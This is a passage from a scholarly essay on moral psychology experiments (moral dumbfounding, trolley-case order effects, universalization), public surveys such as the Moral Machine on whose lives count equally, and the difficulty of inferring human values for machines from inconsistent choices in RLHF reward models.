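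Most real paternalism is not like this. A seat-belt law applies to the minister who proposed it, and people can vote for rules that protect them from their own lapses without thinking that anyone is their superior. A person can also think a friend is wrong about one thing and still regard her as an equal. Quong's objection is therefore more convincing against rules that single out supposedly poor choosers, or that officials impose without the consent of the people affected, than against a pension default that anyone can refuse.

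The law on medical consent in England and Wales is similar. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an unwise decision is not enough to show that an adult lacks the capacity to decide. Doctors have to assess whether the patient can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. If she can, she may refuse treatment that would save her life, even if the doctors think her reasons are foolish.

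## Experiments on moral judgement and how much reasons decide the verdict

Doctors who assess a patient's capacity check that she can weigh information, even if she weighs it badly. Many moral theories make a stronger assumption, that a person reaches a moral verdict by weighing reasons, gives it up if the reasons fail, and would reach it again on the same facts. Psychologists have tested this assumption by rebutting people's reasons and by changing details that should not matter, such as the order of the questions, to see whether the verdicts change.

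### Moral dumbfounding

*The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) opens with a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people who hear the story immediately say the siblings did wrong, and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or predict emotional harm although the story rules it out. Many end up saying they know it is wrong but can't explain why, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

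The original experiment, which Haidt and two colleagues never published in a journal, involved about 30 students at the University of Virginia. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* reports that the students also judged a story about cannibalism and the "Heinz dilemma", in which a man can save his wife's life only by stealing. The experimenters also offered them juice that a sterilised cockroach had been dipped in, and asked them to sign away their souls. The experimenters expected the students to reason about Heinz, but to react strongly to everything else without explaining why. An interviewer then challenged the students' reasons. Approval of what the siblings did rose from 20% to 32%, so argument changed some minds, but about two-thirds of the students still condemned the act.

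Haidt explains this with the social intuitionist model, in which a quick, often emotional intuition produces the verdict. Reasoning comes afterwards, when someone asks for a justification, and serves mainly to influence other people. The person behaves like a lawyer building a case, not a judge looking for the truth. Haidt also uses the model to reinterpret older evidence that beliefs produce verdicts. For example, people who think life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, but they may hold that belief because they already oppose abortion. Haidt is describing how people judge, not recommending it, and notes that moral intuitions often lead to bad public policy.

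Some support for the model comes from research on motivated reasoning, in which people argue towards the conclusion they want. *Moral judgment as information processing* points out that most of this research is about how people judge themselves, such as how clever or healthy they think they are. Moral verdicts are usually about other people, but the review finds that these verdicts can also bias later reasoning.

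Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that people condemn the siblings because they don't believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable parts of it were. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

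In a second study, Royzman and colleagues repeated the interview with 28 students. Twenty-one condemned the siblings, and none of them changed their minds after hearing the counterargument. Fifteen agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding, but all 21 still expected bad consequences for the siblings or people close to them. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, most explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm occurred.

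People can also condemn a risky act that ends well, like driving home drunk without hitting anyone. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, defend this explanation of why people condemn harmless taboo violations. To find people with no such reasons, Royzman and colleagues surveyed another 53 students. Fourteen believed both that nobody came to harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Four of the fourteen had condemned the siblings anyway. After an interview, only one of the four still held all three positions without qualification and so counted as dumbfounded.

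McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, reply that agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced the verdict. Suppose Pat turns down a swim because getting dry is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, and Pat agrees. The crowd was not his reason. In their largest study, 502 people answered online, and 88 of them chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". How many of the 88 were really dumbfounded depends on whom one excludes:

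- Leaving out everyone who agreed with a reason based on harm or on moral norms, as Royzman and colleagues did, reduces the 88 to 9, or 1.8% of all participants.
- Leaving out only people who also gave the reason in their own words and, for harm, applied it consistently reduces the 88 to 69, or 13.7%.

The stricter standard for attributing a reason has some support. Of the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour, 66 had also agreed with one of the reasons for condemning it, so agreement is a poor guide to what decides a verdict. But the consistency test was severe, because people also had to disapprove of boxing and contact sports to pass. Someone may reasonably think it wrong to risk a family relationship but not a broken nose. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

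McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, looked for dumbfounding outside the West, in students in China, in Indians, and in a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. About half of the Chinese and Indian participants who judged four stories said at least once that an act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. In one story, a man is pushed off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. Between 19% and 26% of each group gave that answer about the bridge story, compared with 17–18% of the Chinese and Indian groups for the story about the siblings. Since the man's death is an obvious reason to call the push wrong, some people who chose that answer may have meant only that they couldn't rebut the arguments they had just read.

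### Greene's two processes

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, cite people's inability to justify strong convictions as a central reason for thinking that moral judgement is rapid and unconscious. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives reasoning a larger role. On this theory, automatic emotional responses tend to support verdicts about rights and duties, such as the duty not to kill an innocent person, while slower, controlled reasoning tends to support verdicts that add up consequences.

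Greene tested the theory with versions of the trolley problem, which the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In Switch, you can divert a trolley away from five people and onto a track where it will kill one. In Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into the trolley's path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing, though each act kills one person and saves five.

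In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned volunteers' brains while they judged dozens of dilemmas. "Personal" ones like Push produced more activity in areas associated with emotion than "impersonal" ones like Switch. People who approved of harmful personal acts also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in emotion approved of such acts more often than other people. The following year, Greene and colleagues gave people a distracting task while they judged dilemmas. The task slowed verdicts in favour of saving more lives by about three-quarters of a second and did not slow the others. If those verdicts depended on effort, one would expect the task to make them rarer too, but it didn't.

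Critics have weakened several parts of the case. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 response times and found that a few dilemmas produced the difference. Almost everyone quickly rejected the act proposed in these dilemmas, such as killing a disagreeable boss, which made disapproval look fast in general. Greene accepted the correction. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked people for one answer under time pressure and another after reflection. Most of those who chose to save more lives after reflection had already chosen to do so under pressure. Guy Kahane and colleagues (2015) found that people who approve of sacrificing one person for five show no special concern for the general good elsewhere and tend to be more lenient about plain wrongdoing, so calling their verdicts "utilitarian" may be misleading.

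Reflection doesn't reliably lead people to favour saving the most lives. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences. The broad claim that people make moral judgements by more than one process has held up better than the claim that emotion supports judgements based on duty while reason supports those based on consequences.

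### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether trained philosophers give steadier moral verdicts than other people. They gave philosophers and comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders, and the order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the comparison groups'.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave expertise a better chance to show an effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In Drop, you pull a lever to drop someone into the path of a runaway boxcar. The table gives average ratings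 for all participants. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely ratings vary.

| Case | Rating when seen first | Rating when seen second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

People who had just condemned pushing judged Switch more harshly, apparently to be consistent. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. The researchers found no reliable difference in this order effect between philosophers and the others. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems or said they already had a stable opinion. Of the ethics specialists, 26% rated their two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. This shift was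 larger than among other philosophers, but with only 99 specialists, the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also told half of the participants to think about other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, yet order affected them just as much. They also judged Push slightly worse and Drop clearly worse than the others did, the opposite of what one would expect if deliberation favoured saving the greater number. The philosophers were equally prone to framing effects when the researchers described deaths as lives saved.

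Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which philosophers did unusually well on arithmetic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, so the order effects don't mean that philosophers reason badly in general. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later research has confirmed these effects in philosophers.

It may not be irrational to be influenced by order. Someone who sees Switch first rates it before thinking about pushing anyone, while someone who sees it second can compare the two cases and may have learned something from doing so. If so, people who have seen both cases should agree on the principle behind them, whatever the order. That principle is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. The evidence is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine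 after one order and 46% after the other. In the follow-up, the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference that could easily be chance.

### From experiments to distrust of intuitions

Singer and Greene use findings like these to argue that some moral intuitions deserve little trust. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining where it comes from. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Singer suggests that humans evolved in small groups where violence was always at close quarters, so the thought of pushing someone sets off an alarm and the thought of moving a switch does not. The argument can be put in three steps:

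1. People judge pushing to be worse than diverting the trolley because pushing is close and physical.
2. It makes no moral difference whether a killing is close and physical.
3. Therefore the difference in people's verdicts is not good evidence of a moral difference.

Selim Berker replied in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009) that the moral conclusion depends on the second step, which no experiment supplies, because someone has to decide by ordinary moral reflection which features of an act matter. The evolutionary explanation doesn't help, because the intuition that five deaths are worse than one presumably has an evolutionary history too.

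Berker is right about the second step, but experiments still contribute the first, because people can't always tell by introspection what their verdicts respond to. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, for example, the average scores were 5.3 for Push, 4.5 for Drop and 3.7 for Switch. Replacing the shove with a lever removes about half of the gap between Push and Switch. The other half is between two killings by lever, and the obvious difference between them is that one uses a person's death as a means. Many philosophers think this difference matters a great deal, so even someone who accepts Singer's second step has debunked only part of the intuition.

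Order effects avoid Berker's objection almost entirely, since hardly anyone thinks an act becomes worse because of what the judge read a minute earlier. But they don't support Singer's side, because verdicts on Switch were the least stable and verdicts on Push the most. If instability is a reason for distrust, it counts more against the common view that diverting the trolley is acceptable than against the view that pushing is wrong.

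Joshua May offers a more general defence in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that sweeping debunking arguments face a dilemma, because influences that substantially affect many moral beliefs, such as attention to whether harm was intended, are usually reasonable, while clearly irrelevant influences, such as disgust, usually have small effects. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined experiments in which researchers provoked disgust, for example with a bad smell, and found that it made moral verdicts harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. The effect disappeared after correction for unpublished results. The order effect on Switch is harder for May to dismiss, because it is irrelevant and fairly large. Even so, if order pushes people in only one direction, it determined whether about a fifth of them gave Push and Switch the same rating, and made no difference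 to the rest.

### "What if everyone did that?"

May also denies that reasoning has to be conscious. A person may infer a verdict from facts about intentions and consequences without noticing the inference, much as a fluent speaker applies grammar. If verdicts change when a relevant fact changes but no more vivid detail does, that would be evidence for this kind of reasoning.

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on the question "What if everyone did that?", which people ask when one person's act is harmless but would be harmful if others copied it. In one story, a man at a lake wants to use a powerful new fishing hook. One such hook does no damage, but the fish would die out if too many people used them. Nobody else is going to use one, but the experimenters varied how many other people would like to. Participants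 found the man's act less acceptable when many others were interested than when few were, although its actual effect on the fish was the same.

A simple version of the calculation shows why. Let U(k) be how well the community does if k people use the hook, and let n be the number who would like to. Someone who looks only at the act's consequences compares

U(1) with U(0)

while someone who universalises compares

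U(n) with U(0)

Suppose the lake can support three of these hooks. If two people are interested, both comparisons favour allowing the hook. If ten are interested, the first comparison still favours it, but the second does not, because ten hooks would empty the lake of fish. Levine and colleagues built a computational model of such judgements, tested its numerical predictions against people's verdicts, and compared it with alternative models. They found a similar pattern in children.

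Royzman and colleagues' objection to the story of the siblings also applies here. Participants who read that ten people want the hook may not believe that nobody else will use it, in which case they are only predicting harm. But they would still be reasoning from facts to a verdict. A flash of feeling is a poor explanation, because the number of people who want a fishing hook doesn't affect how disgusting it is.

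In a later study, *When it's not out of line to get out of line*, participants watched figures in a virtual world queue for water and judged those who left the line to get it sooner. The researchers simulated what would happen if every figure went straight for the water, and proposed that people consider this alongside welfare and harm. *How do People Universalize?* points out that such a world is extremely complex to imagine, since everyone in it is anticipating everyone else's moves. It compares models of how people with limited time and computing power might imagine it.

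These results also suggest another explanation for dumbfounding. People who universalise without noticing could reach a verdict for a good reason but be unable to state it when an interviewer asks. Failing to explain a verdict is therefore weak evidence that no reason produced it.

### Rules drawn from people's verdicts

If someone writes moral rules for a machine by collecting people's verdicts on cases and finding the principle that fits them best, that principle will depend partly on how the questions were put. Suppose a designer takes a majority vote on Drop and Switch to decide whether a machine should treat killing as a means as worse than killing as a side effect. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, 46% of people rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, so the majority saw a difference. When Drop came first, 70% rated them the same, which would lead the designer to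 write the opposite rule.

Randomising the order stops one order from deciding the result, but it doesn't reveal a settled opinion. With half of the people in each order, about 58% would rate the cases the same, but that figure averages two conflicting answers. Asking people for the principle directly gives another result. Of the participants who saw Drop, 57% of philosophers and 50% of the others then said that killing as a means is worse. Since most people who saw Drop had rated it the same as Switch, some must have rated the cases the same and also endorsed a principle that distinguishes them. A designer could show those people the conflict and let them revise either answer, as Royzman and colleagues did with their four students. That takes longer than counting votes and introduces the interviewer's own influence.

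A designer can infer little about how much a person should count from the fact that their verdict is unsteady. A student who can't explain why she condemns Julie and Mark still has interests and the capacity to reason.

The results for philosophers matter more for equal authority. Anyone who wants experts to make moral decisions, as Plato did, needs evidence that experts judge better, and on these cases a doctorate in philosophy did not even make people's verdicts more stable. This supports equal authority only modestly, because philosophers may still be better at spotting bad arguments, and the experiments did not measure whose verdicts were correct.

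## Surveys on whether people count lives equally

If a designer lets public opinion decide whose life a machine should save first, the result depends on how researchers measured that opinion. They have put such questions to millions of people, and the answers change a great deal when people can say that the lives count the same. Surveys show what people endorse when asked in a particular way, but not whether they are right. Survey results matter most to a theory like Killmister's, in which equal standing is a status people confer. It would be hard to say that a society had conferred equal standing on homeless people if most of its members thought homeless people counted for less.

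### The Moral Machine

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report the results of a website that went online in June 2016. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and had to choose whether it would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby, an elderly man, a homeless person, an executive and a dog.

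Each session had 13 dilemmas, two each about age, gender, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives, and one that was entirely random. In an age dilemma, every character on one side was younger than a matching character on the other. The software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The published results cover 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

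For each trait, the researchers calculated an average effect. For age, it is

effect = P(spare the younger group) − P(spare the older group)

where each P is a probability averaged over everything else that varied. The effect was 0.49. Since one group always survives, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The effect for social status was 0.35, which means that executives survived in roughly two-thirds of their contests with homeless people. Only the preferences for humans over pets (0.58) and for more lives over fewer (0.51) were stronger than the preference for the young.

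An average effect doesn't show how many people have a preference. Suppose 35% of visitors always spared the executives, while the other 65% ignored status and so spared them half the time by chance. Executives would then survive in 35% + 32.5% = 67.5% of the dilemmas, which gives an effect of 0.35. The published figure fits a population in which most people ignore status, or one in which everybody slightly favors executives.

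The size of the effect also depends on which dilemmas the software produced. According to Awad and colleagues, the effect of age would have been about half as large if they had given equal weight to dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides.

The visitors chose to take part, and most were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data, the strongest preferences hardly changed. This suggests that the skew in age and education had little effect on those preferences, but reweighting cannot correct for other traits that draw people to a website about fatal crashes. The preferences also varied between countries. People in more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian and Islamic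 countries.

Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as decisive, but suggested that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for machine ethics. One of these, favouring the young, conflicts with a German rule against weighing personal features.

### An option to treat people equally

A visitor who thought a car should ignore gender could not say so, because each dilemma offered only two outcomes. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this forced choice created the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how designers should program self-driving cars. Some had to choose which group the car should kill, while others could also answer that it should treat both groups' lives equally.

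When respondents had to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, and 96.1% would save children rather than elderly people. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it for gender and 77.3% for age. Bigman and Gray compare the forced-choice method to making people choose between killing a Black person and killing a white one. The results might reveal racial bias, but they would not show that anyone wanted cars to discriminate by race.

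In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not, though it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half the questions. This looks like a framing effect, but the second study also used a different online panel, so wording may not explain the whole drop.

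Awad and colleagues added that visitors to the website could have ignored age and decided on other grounds, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so. But it would have vanished only if nearly everyone had ignored age or if opposite preferences had cancelled out. An effect of 0.49 could arise even if 51% of visitors ignored age.

Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished data in their reply. After finishing their dilemmas, some visitors saw a slider for each trait and could set it anywhere between, for example, a baby and an elderly person. The midpoint meant treating the two equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, the number of lives or obeying the law. Status was the only trait on which the slider settings clearly contradicted the earlier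 choices. Awad and colleagues concluded that the dilemmas had probably exposed a bias against low-status people that the visitors would not want a car to act on.

The slider data are weaker evidence on age than their size suggests. Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own choices, so a visitor who had just saved several children would find the age slider already near the baby. In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024) suggest that people may have left it there to avoid contradicting themselves.

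They also ask what participants understood by "equally", which could mean that the car ignores who people are or that it picks at random. The difference matters when one group is larger. In Bigman and Gray's first study, 39.7% wanted the car to treat a larger and a smaller group equally. If that meant choosing at random, the car would kill the larger group half the time, but hardly anyone said they wanted to save fewer people. The philosopher John Taurek defended tossing a coin in such cases because it gives everyone the same chance of survival. But a utilitarian who counts each life equally will save the larger group, so participants who rejected equal treatment of the groups may still have valued each person's life equally.

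In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) gave 102 people dilemmas in which a car would kill either a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, or a man or a woman. Instead of choosing a victim, participants could have the car stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Staying on course was the most popular of these rules (76%), followed by chance (67%) and alternation (61%). Staying on course ignores personal traits, but it doesn't give people equal chances, because whoever is already in the car's path dies.

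The table compares the effects from the Moral Machine with the share of people who preferred equal or impartial treatment in the two later studies.

| Trait | Effect in the Moral Machine | Bigman and Gray, reworded question | Paulo and colleagues, definite rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.12 | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Fitness | 0.16 | 88.8% | not asked |
| Social status | 0.35 | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Obeying the law | 0.35 | at most 46.9% | not asked |
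| Age | 0.49 | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| Number of lives | 0.51 | 17.9% | not asked |

Bigman and Gray are right about gender, fitness and status, because most people choose equality when they can, and the slider data show the same preference. The preference for executives in the Moral Machine results is therefore a poor guide to what people want a car to do. Awad and colleagues are right that many people want to save the young even when they could choose otherwise. The share who would save them was 22% when the alternative was to "treat equally", 39% with the more neutral wording and 59% when the alternative was a definite rule. The 59% figure comes from a small sample, and different people took part each time, but the spread makes it hard to name any one percentage as the public's view.

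Most of Bigman and Gray's second group rejected equality on only one personal trait, obeying the law, with 53.1% preferring to spare people who were crossing legally. This is consistent with basic equality, since someone can think a jaywalker should bear the risk he created without thinking he counts for less.

Researchers still use the forced choices as a record of human values. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a voter whose preferences come from the website's data. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how closely their choices match the 2018 averages, so a model that ignored social status would score lower.

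### Flipping a coin between kidney patients

Hospitals regularly have fewer kidneys than patients who need them, while few drivers will ever face a Moral Machine dilemma. For *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) described 15 pairs of imaginary patients to American volunteers, giving each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children. Only one patient in each pair could have a kidney, and the other would probably die within a year. One group of 60 had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

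| Answer | Had to pick a patient | Could flip a coin |
|---|---|---|
| The more popular patient | 751 (83%) | 581 (62%) |
| The less popular patient | 149 (17%) | 74 (8%) |
| Flip a coin | not offered | 275 (30%) |

People flipped the coin in 30% of cases, but the share varied a lot between pairs of patients. In one pair, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose gave the kidney to the same patient, while 35 of the 62 who could flip a coin flipped it. McElfresh and colleagues also report that when two patients differed only by one drink a week, people who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker, but most people who could flip a coin did. A machine trained on the forced choices would learn to treat one extra drink a week as a good reason to let a patient die.

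Researchers often assume that people are undecided only when two options seem about equally good, and that they pick at random if they have to choose. If so, splitting the 275 coin flips evenly between the patients should reproduce the results of the group that had to choose, but it gives the popular patient 77% of the votes rather than the actual 83%. Leaving the flips out gives 89%, which is too high. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the flips would have gone to the popular patient in a forced choice. Many people seem to lean towards one patient but would rather not let that decide who lives.

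The researchers' statistical test treated all the answers as independent, although each person gave 15. With about 60 people in each group, a few habitual coin-flippers could account for much of the difference. In a larger study, with 132 people in each group, the researchers compared explanations for the flipping. People might flip because the patients are too similar, because both have a strong claim, or because each is better in some respects and worse in others, but no single explanation fitted everyone. Both groups had similar preferences, favouring younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependants.

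Choosing a coin flip therefore doesn't always show that someone counts both lives equally. He may choose it because he thinks both patients have an equal claim to the kidney, or because he doesn't want to be responsible for a death.

### Saving the young without ranking the old

Suppose a car can save either a girl of 8 or a man of 78. People could choose the girl for at least three reasons that do not imply that the man has lower standing:

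- She would lose perhaps 75 years of life and he would lose perhaps 10. Someone who gives every year the same weight, whoever lives it, will save her.
- He has already had a long life, and fairness may require giving her the chance of one.
- Anyone who lives long enough is first young and then old, so a rule that favours the young can treat people alike over their whole lives. A rule that favours executives can't, because most people never become executives.

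All three reasons have critics. For instance, if only years count, the girl outweighs seven 78-year-old men. But people who accept any of these reasons can consistently believe that the man's pain matters as much as the girl's, and that robbing or humiliating him would be just as wrong.

The Moral Machine cannot distinguish these reasons from a belief that old people matter less, because the younger characters presumably also have more years ahead of them. Other questions could, such as one in which the girl and the man are in the same pain, which will last an hour, and there is only one dose of painkiller. Someone who only counts years of life has no reason to favour the girl, but someone who thinks the old have lower standing does. A researcher could also describe two patients, aged 30 and 70, who would each live one more year with treatment. Counting years gives no reason to prefer either,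 so a person who chose the younger patient might be thinking of fairness over a whole life or might rank the old lower. The painkiller question would help to show which.

The preference for executives is harder to explain without assuming that visitors ranked people. The website didn't say that executives support more dependants or do more for the economy, though visitors might have assumed this and favoured executives for their usefulness to others rather than for higher standing. The slider data suggest that many visitors did not endorse the preference when they saw it stated.

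### Grading humans and animals

Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) asked about moral standing more directly in *Moral Expansiveness*. They gave participants a list of 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, murderers, animals and plants. Participants placed each in one of four zones, from an inner circle for those who deserve the highest moral concern to an area outside for those who deserve none. Each placement scores from 3 down to 0, so totals can range from 0 to 90. People with higher totals were more willing to put humanitarian and environmental concerns ahead of their own interests.

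This method allows ties, so someone who believes in basic equality could put every human in the inner circle. But the descriptions of the zones combine how much concern an entity deserves with how responsible the participant feels for its treatment. A father who puts his daughter in the inner circle and a foreign child in the next one may believe the children have equal standing but that he owes more to his own. The total score is therefore better evidence of how widely people's concern extends than of whether they believe in basic equality.

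*Humans First* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) tested why people rank humans above animals. If the reason is that humans have more advanced minds, the preference should disappear when an animal's mind is as advanced as a human's. In six studies with more than 2,000 participants, most people gave priority to the human even when the animal was described as having equal or greater mental capacities. When everything else was equal, participants gave more weight to individuals with greater mental capacities, but they thought these capacities mattered more for animals than for humans.

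These answers count against the grounding claim as a description of what ordinary people believe. Participants attributed humans' higher standing mostly to their membership in the human species, and most did not attribute it to reason or to mental capacity in general. Many also thought that members of any species should favour their own, much as Nozick suggested.

These findings do not answer Arneson's objection to Nozick, because a widely shared preference for one's own kind could still be a prejudice. They do mean that a machine that ranked beings by mental capacity would depart from most people's judgements, and that evidence of poor reasoning would probably not persuade many people that some humans matter less than others.

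### Endorsing a rule and living under it

People can also endorse a rule without wanting to follow it themselves. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier research in which three members of the Moral Machine team questioned nearly 2,000 people about self-driving cars. Participants thought a car should value the lives of its occupants and of pedestrians equally, but they would rather buy one that put the occupants first.

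Both answers may be sincere. A person asked how cars in general should behave has to consider everyone on the road, while a buyer is thinking about who will ride in the car. Each buyer is safer in a car that protects its occupants, whatever other people drive, but if everyone buys one, they could all end up worse off, like the farmers who both steal from each other. The purchase was hypothetical, so the survey shows only which car people say they would buy.

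## Mathematical results and rating data on learning values from inconsistent people

In surveys, people say directly how a machine should behave. Developers more often train a system to infer people's values from their choices or ratings, a process called reward inference. Inferring what someone wants from a choice requires an assumption about how well she chooses. Someone who walks past a restaurant may dislike the food, or she may not have noticed the sign.

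### The noisy-rationality model

The most common assumption is the noisy-rationality model. When a person chooses between options A and B, it gives the probability that she picks A as

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(uA − uB)))

Here uA and uB are the values of the two options to her, exp is the exponential function, and b measures how reliably she picks the option she values more. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) call b the rationality constant. If b is 0, she picks at random, and as b grows, she comes closer to always picking the better option. When b is 1, she picks an option 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more than the other, and 99% of the time if it is worth 5 more.

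RLHF uses the same formula, usually under the name of the Bradley-Terry model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out the steps. Developers first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, so that the scores predict raters' comparisons of two answers as well as possible:

P(a rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(r₁ − r₂)))

They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Developers typically use one fixed b for every rater and comparison, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). Under the formula, raters sometimes make mistakes, but less often as the difference in value grows, and they never prefer the worse option more than half the time.

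The disease problem breaks that pattern. Call the certain programme A and the gamble B. With b set to 1, the formula rearranges to

uA − uB = ln(P(A) / (1 − P(A)))

| Description of the programmes | Share choosing A | Implied gap, uA − uB |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 72% | +0.94 |
| Deaths | 22% | −1.27 |
| Both groups pooled | 47% | −0.12 |

Programme A comes out clearly better under one description and clearly worse under the other. Changing b rescales both gaps (b = 2 halves them), but no positive b gives them the same sign. A developer who pooled the answers without recording the wording would conclude that people are nearly indifferent, though most people in each group leaned clearly one way. The pooled answers would produce the same near-zero gap if 47% of people firmly preferred A and 53% firmly preferred B, so the developer could also mistake disagreement for indifference.

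A developer who did record the wording could add a term for its effect, but would then have to decide which description distorts people's choices. If both distort them equally in opposite directions, the underlying gap is −0.16. If only the description by deaths distorts them, the gap is +0.94, and if only the description by lives saved does, it is −1.27. All three versions fit the answers perfectly, but the second implies that people really prefer one programme, while the first and third imply that they prefer the other.

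### Why any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is general. They assume that the observer knows a person's complete pattern of behaviour, π, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. An explanation of π combines the person's values R, which score each action in each situation, with a decision procedure p, which turns values into behaviour. The explanation fits if p(R) = π.

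The proof that any values can fit takes one line. For any set of values, there is a decision procedure that ignores them and produces π regardless. Other explanations fit just as well. The table lists four for a woman who chooses the certain programme when she reads about lives saved and the gamble when she reads about deaths. Three are Armstrong and Mindermann's artificial explanations, and the fourth is a sensible one added here.

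| Her values | Her decision procedure | What a machine serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| None, since all outcomes are the same to her | A reflex that produces these answers | Anything |
| 1 for giving exactly these answers, 0 for any others | Perfect: she always does what she values most | Copy her, wording effect included |
| −1 for giving exactly these answers, 0 for any others | Perfectly perverse: she always does what she values least | Give the opposite answers |
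| Saving lives, with some attitude to risk | Mostly sound, but swayed by wording | Give the same answer under both descriptions |

Watching her for longer would not help, because all four explanations make the same predictions in every situation. This ambiguity is worse than the familiar one, that doubling all of someone's values leaves her choices unchanged, because the explanations in the table imply opposite actions for a machine, while doubling doesn't alter what she would want it to do. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does without information about someone's values, its loss under some possible values is at least half the worst possible loss.

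Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The argument then has three steps:

1. The values and the decision procedure together generate the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
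2. Each artificial explanation consists of that program and a few short instructions, such as "score 1 for whatever this program does". If the behaviour takes a million bits to describe and the instructions take a hundred, the artificial explanations are about as short as any explanation can be.
3. Anyone can take a fitting explanation, reverse the sign of all the values, and have the decision procedure reverse them back. This adds very little length, so a person's true values and their exact opposites are about equally simple.

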